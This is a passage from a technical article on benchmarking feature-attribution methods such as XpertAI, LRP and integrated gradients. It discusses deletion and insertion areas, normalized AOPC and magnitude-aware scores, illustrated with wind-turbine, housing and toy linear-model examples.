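| Red wine | +19.8% | +10.6% |
| Friedman (simulated data) | +12.6% | +1.9% |
| California housing | +2.5% | +9.7% |
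| Diabetes | +3.8% | +4.4% |

Percentages make sense here because the chance level of the summed area is zero. They would be misleading for ABC alone. If random orders average −10, for example, a rise in ABC from 5 to 10 does not double the improvement over chance.

All ten changes are improvements, but the test favors XpertAI because XpertAI's attributions explain the difference from a chosen output, and the test measures the difference from cases at that output. Plain LRP measures from an output of zero, and integrated gradients started from the average of all inputs, so neither matched the test's reference points. This probably explains why LRP gained much more on the digits. A stronger control would run ordinary integrated gradients from the same reference points as the test. If that scored as well as XpertAI, the range experts would be unnecessary for this purpose.

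A method can also gain a large percentage and still score below another method. With six bands on the digits, XpertAI raised LRP's score from 0.46 to 0.75, but plain integrated gradients already scored 1.22, and XpertAI raised that only to 1.23. With nine bands, plain integrated gradients scored 1.32. The plain method does not use the bands, so the increase presumably comes from the change in test cases and reference points.

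### Known losses in a wind turbine

A wind turbine case study gives more independent evidence, because it compares the attributions with known losses. A turbine loses power when it does not face the wind squarely, a fault called yaw misalignment. Letzgus and colleagues took two years of records from a two-megawatt turbine and added random misalignments of up to 15 degrees. Below the wind speed at which the turbine reaches full power, they multiplied the recorded output by the cube of the cosine of the angle, which reduces output by about 10% at 15 degrees.

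They trained a network on the altered records and compared the attribution for misalignment with the loss they had inserted. Ordinary LRP systematically overestimated the losses. XpertAI, with five bands for the turbine's operating regions, was much closer on average.

The known losses describe the data, which the network only approximates, with a typical error of just under 36 kilowatts. A misalignment of 10 degrees reduces an output of 1,000 kilowatts by about 45 kilowatts, so the network's error could make a single attribution wrong. Averaging over many records reduces this problem.

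The comparison covers only LRP and omits a simple alternative, which is to set the misalignment to zero and run the network again. This estimates how much power the turbine would produce in the same weather without the fault, which is what the operator wants to know. It requires no attribution method.

### Adding the two areas

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) gave XpertAI's designers the idea of adding the areas. The paper studied how the choice of replacement pixels affects tests of image classifiers. The researchers combined two versions of the ResNet50 network, four patch sizes and five ways of filling the removed patches to make 40 versions of the test, and used each one to rank the same attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs.

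Blücher and colleagues got 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the most important patches first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. They warn that someone could promote almost any method by choosing the version of the test in which it does best. When they scored the area between the two curves, they got only seven rankings, which differed in the order of neighboring or low-ranked methods.

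The improvement occurs because random orders score differently in each version. Suppose a network copes well with missing patches, so that a random order has an area of 0.9. When the most important patches go first, an attribution can beat the random order by lowering the area by up to 0.9. When the least important go first, it can raise the area by only 0.1, so the methods look almost the same. In the combined test, these two margins always add up to 1. The variance of LRP's score over the 40 versions was 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate tests and 0.0005 for the combined one.

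Agreement between the versions does not show that the shared ranking is right, and the total of 1 is available only because probabilities have an upper limit. The CERN results of Hama and colleagues allow a rough check for regression. Across their three reference policies, Kernel SHAP's two scores add up to 35.3, 42.2 and 31.1 GeV. The highest sum is 36% above the lowest, a smaller spread than for either score alone. LIME's sums were 33.2, 37.9 and 13.3 GeV. Adding the areas removed much of the variation for Kernel SHAP but did not remove LIME's sharp drop with the average reference.

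Adding the areas also hides the difference between them, which is a useful sign of interactions, so both scores are worth reporting along with their sum.

### Scores from different models

Correct attributions can still get different scores on different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with models that have four binary features. Two of them are linear:

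f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With every feature set to 1, both models output 1. The correct attributions are the coefficients. Removing the features one at a time in the correct order lowers the output of f₁ by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, so its AOPC is 0.75. The output of f₂ drops by a total of 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, so its AOPC is 0.90. f₂ scores higher only because it depends mostly on one feature.

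ABC has the same problem. When a run changes all n features, its AOPC converts directly into the deletion score:

ABC' = n × AOPC − (n + 1)/2 × (f(x) − f(x'))

Subtracting the straight line gives 0.5 for f₁ and 1.1 for f₂, which makes the relative gap larger. Subtracting the average score of random orders would not help either, because that average is zero for both models.

Edin and colleagues also give two models with interactions. In one, the output keeps the contribution of a pair of features as long as either of them is present. In the other, both must be present. The table adds the largest possible value of ABC + ABC', divided by the number of features:

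| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Largest summed area per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, spread over four features (f₁) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Linear, mostly one feature (f₂) | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Either feature of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Both features of a pair are needed | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.20 |

The last two models have very different AOPC limits but the same maximum once the areas are added, so adding the areas removes the difference between these two kinds of interaction. The maximum still differs between a model that relies on one feature and one that relies on several, so sums from different models are not comparable.

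#### Dividing by the difference in output

One way to remove the units is to divide the summed area by f(x') − f(x). For the two homes in the original example, the summed area is 100 and the prices differ by 20, so the ratio is 5. In the version where both homes cost 100, the summed area is still 100, but the difference is zero, so the ratio is undefined. If the prices differed by 0.1, the ratio would be about 1,000.

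Averaging such ratios lets the pairs with the most similar predictions dominate. If two pairs each have an area of 100 but their predicted prices differ by 20 and 0.1, their ratios are 5 and 1,000, which average 502.5. Dividing the total area by the total difference in price gives 200/20.1, or about 10, which is much more stable. Choosing a reference output well away from the prediction also helps.

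Even a stable ratio has no fixed maximum. In an additive model where all effects have the same sign, ABC/n cannot exceed half the difference in output. When effects have opposite signs, the curve can go far beyond both end points, and the ratio then mostly measures how much the effects cancel.

#### Dividing by the best attainable score

Edin and colleagues instead compare each score with the lowest and highest that any order could get on the same model and input:

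normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

The equation in the paper subtracts the highest score in the numerator, which would put every result between −1 and 0, but the algorithm later in the paper subtracts the lowest. Subtracting the lowest gives the right order a score of 1 for both f₁ and f₂. The method applies to regression unchanged. For a given pair of points, ABC' is a rescaled and shifted AOPC, so both have the same normalized value.

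Edin and colleagues tested the idea on twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five collections of texts. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared unnormalized scores across models, and they think those studies' conclusions may need re-examining.

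Normalization often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. The rank correlation between the original and normalized scores ranged from 0.25 to 1 for ranking models, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for ranking attribution methods. The researchers therefore consider normalization unnecessary for ranking methods on a single model.

That advice is reasonable for their data but can fail in regression, where a few pairs may have much larger areas than the rest. Suppose the best attainable scores for two pairs of houses are 50 and 5. Method A scores 45 and 1, and method B scores 35 and 4, so A has the higher average, 23 against 19.5. Dividing each score by the best attainable score for that pair gives A 0.9 and 0.2 and B 0.7 and 0.8, so B now has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.55. Averaging the original scores gives more weight to pairs with more money at stake, while averaging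 the normalized scores counts every pair equally.

For the summed area, a simpler ratio is enough. Reversing an order exchanges the two curves, which turns the sum into its negative. The worst possible sum is therefore the negative of the best, and random orders average zero, so

(ABC + ABC')/(largest possible ABC + ABC')

runs from −1 to 1, with chance at 0. For the two homes with the bonus, the best sum is 115. An attribution that puts the lift before the floor area has a sum of 75, or 0.65 of the best. With the other normalization, chance for the insertion score of these homes would be 0.48, and in a model with strong interactions it could be much further from one half.

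The ratio is undefined if every order gets the same sum. In the earlier example of a home with a garage and a driveway, every order scores +10 and −10, so the ratio is 0/0. Such a pair cannot distinguish between attributions, so the tester should exclude it and report how many pairs were excluded.

Finding the best score takes many more predictions than the test itself. Edin and colleagues describe their exact version as a search through all n! orders of a text's n features. The longest of their short texts has 12 features, which gives 479 million orders. Dynamic programming needs 4,096 predictions for the same text. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues used beam search. Keeping five partial orders at each step was enough for most datasets. This took about a minute for a text of 100 words or word parts on a model with 110 million parameters. News articles required 1,000 partial orders, possibly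 because several words had to go together before the output changed. If the search misses the best order, an attribution can score above 1.

A normalized score shows how close an attribution came to the best order, but not why it fell short. On long Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalized score of 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model processes text in a way that violates the methods' assumptions, such as feature independence, but they have not tested this.

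The following comparisons are reasonable:

| What differs between the scores | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Only the attribution method | The original scores on the same pairs of points |
| The unit of the output, such as dollars or cents | The original scores after conversion |
| The pairs of points, the model or the data set | The summed area as a share of the best attainable sum for each pair |
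| The use of hybrids or cohort means | None, because the scores measure different things |

The ratio in the third row puts the scores on a common scale, but different reference points still correspond to different questions. If the ratio is 0.8 for "why above 0?" and 0.6 for "why above 50?", the second may be lower because the reference points near 50 share more feature values with the target, or because the remaining effects are more alike and so harder to rank. The lower ratio does not mean that the model's high predictions are harder to explain.

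### The order of features and the size of their attributions

However it is normalized, an area depends only on the order of the attributions. For the original two homes, the correct attributions for floor area, lift and distance to the station are 30, 10 and −20. Attributions of 12, 10 and −2 also add up to the price difference of 20 and get the same ABC, but they make floor area and the lift look almost equally important and the distance to the station almost irrelevant.

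*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes a score for image classifiers that also uses the sizes of the attributions. After each step, it compares the model's output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the share of the total absolute attribution that belongs to the pixels changed so far. As a penalty, the score subtracts the average gap between these two curves from the insertion area and adds it to the deletion area.

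The penalty can reverse a ranking. For a photograph of a warplane, two heatmaps had insertion areas of 0.992 and 0.975. Subtracting their penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 gave final scores of 0.809 and 0.908. The paper presents this reversal as correct because the second heatmap looks like a sharper, less noisy version of the first. But that judgement is based on appearance, and a model might really use the faint pixels. The paper also reports that the new score is four times as sensitive to changes in the attributions as existing scores, twice as consistent, and 1.6 times as stable when the reference image changes.

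This score does not suit regression without changes. On the two homes, floor area has half of the total absolute attribution, 30 out of 60, but changing it raises the price by one and a half times the final price difference, so the score would penalize the correct attribution. Rescaling the output also requires dividing by f(x') − f(x), which may be zero.

A version for regression could keep the signs and the units. After each step, it would add the attributions of the changed features to f(x) and compare the sum with the model's actual prediction. For the attribution of 30, 10 and −20, the sum matches the prediction at every step. The attribution of 12, 10 and −2 gives sums of 112, 122 and 120, while the model predicts 130, 140 and 120, so the average error is 12,000 dollars.

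Other tests change randomly chosen sets of features instead of following the attribution's order. Cai and colleagues mention tests that measure the correlation between the attributions and the resulting changes in the prediction. Correlation is a weak check on the size of the attributions, because multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged. Adding a constant to every attribution also leaves it unchanged if each trial changes the same number of features. For single-feature changes on the two homes, the attribution of 12, 10 and −2 is badly wrong about the station but still has a correlation of 0.96 with the true effects, so the size of the error is more informative here.

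Interactions between features also limit these tests. Edin and colleagues note that when either of two features is enough to produce the full effect, no pair of attributions can match both the separate effects and the joint one. If the garage and the driveway each get an attribution of 20, the attributions match the separate effects but add up to 40, when the joint effect is 20. If each gets 10, the sum is correct but each attribution is half the separate effect. The smallest possible error therefore depends on the model, so comparing these errors between models requires the same kind of normalization as comparing areas.
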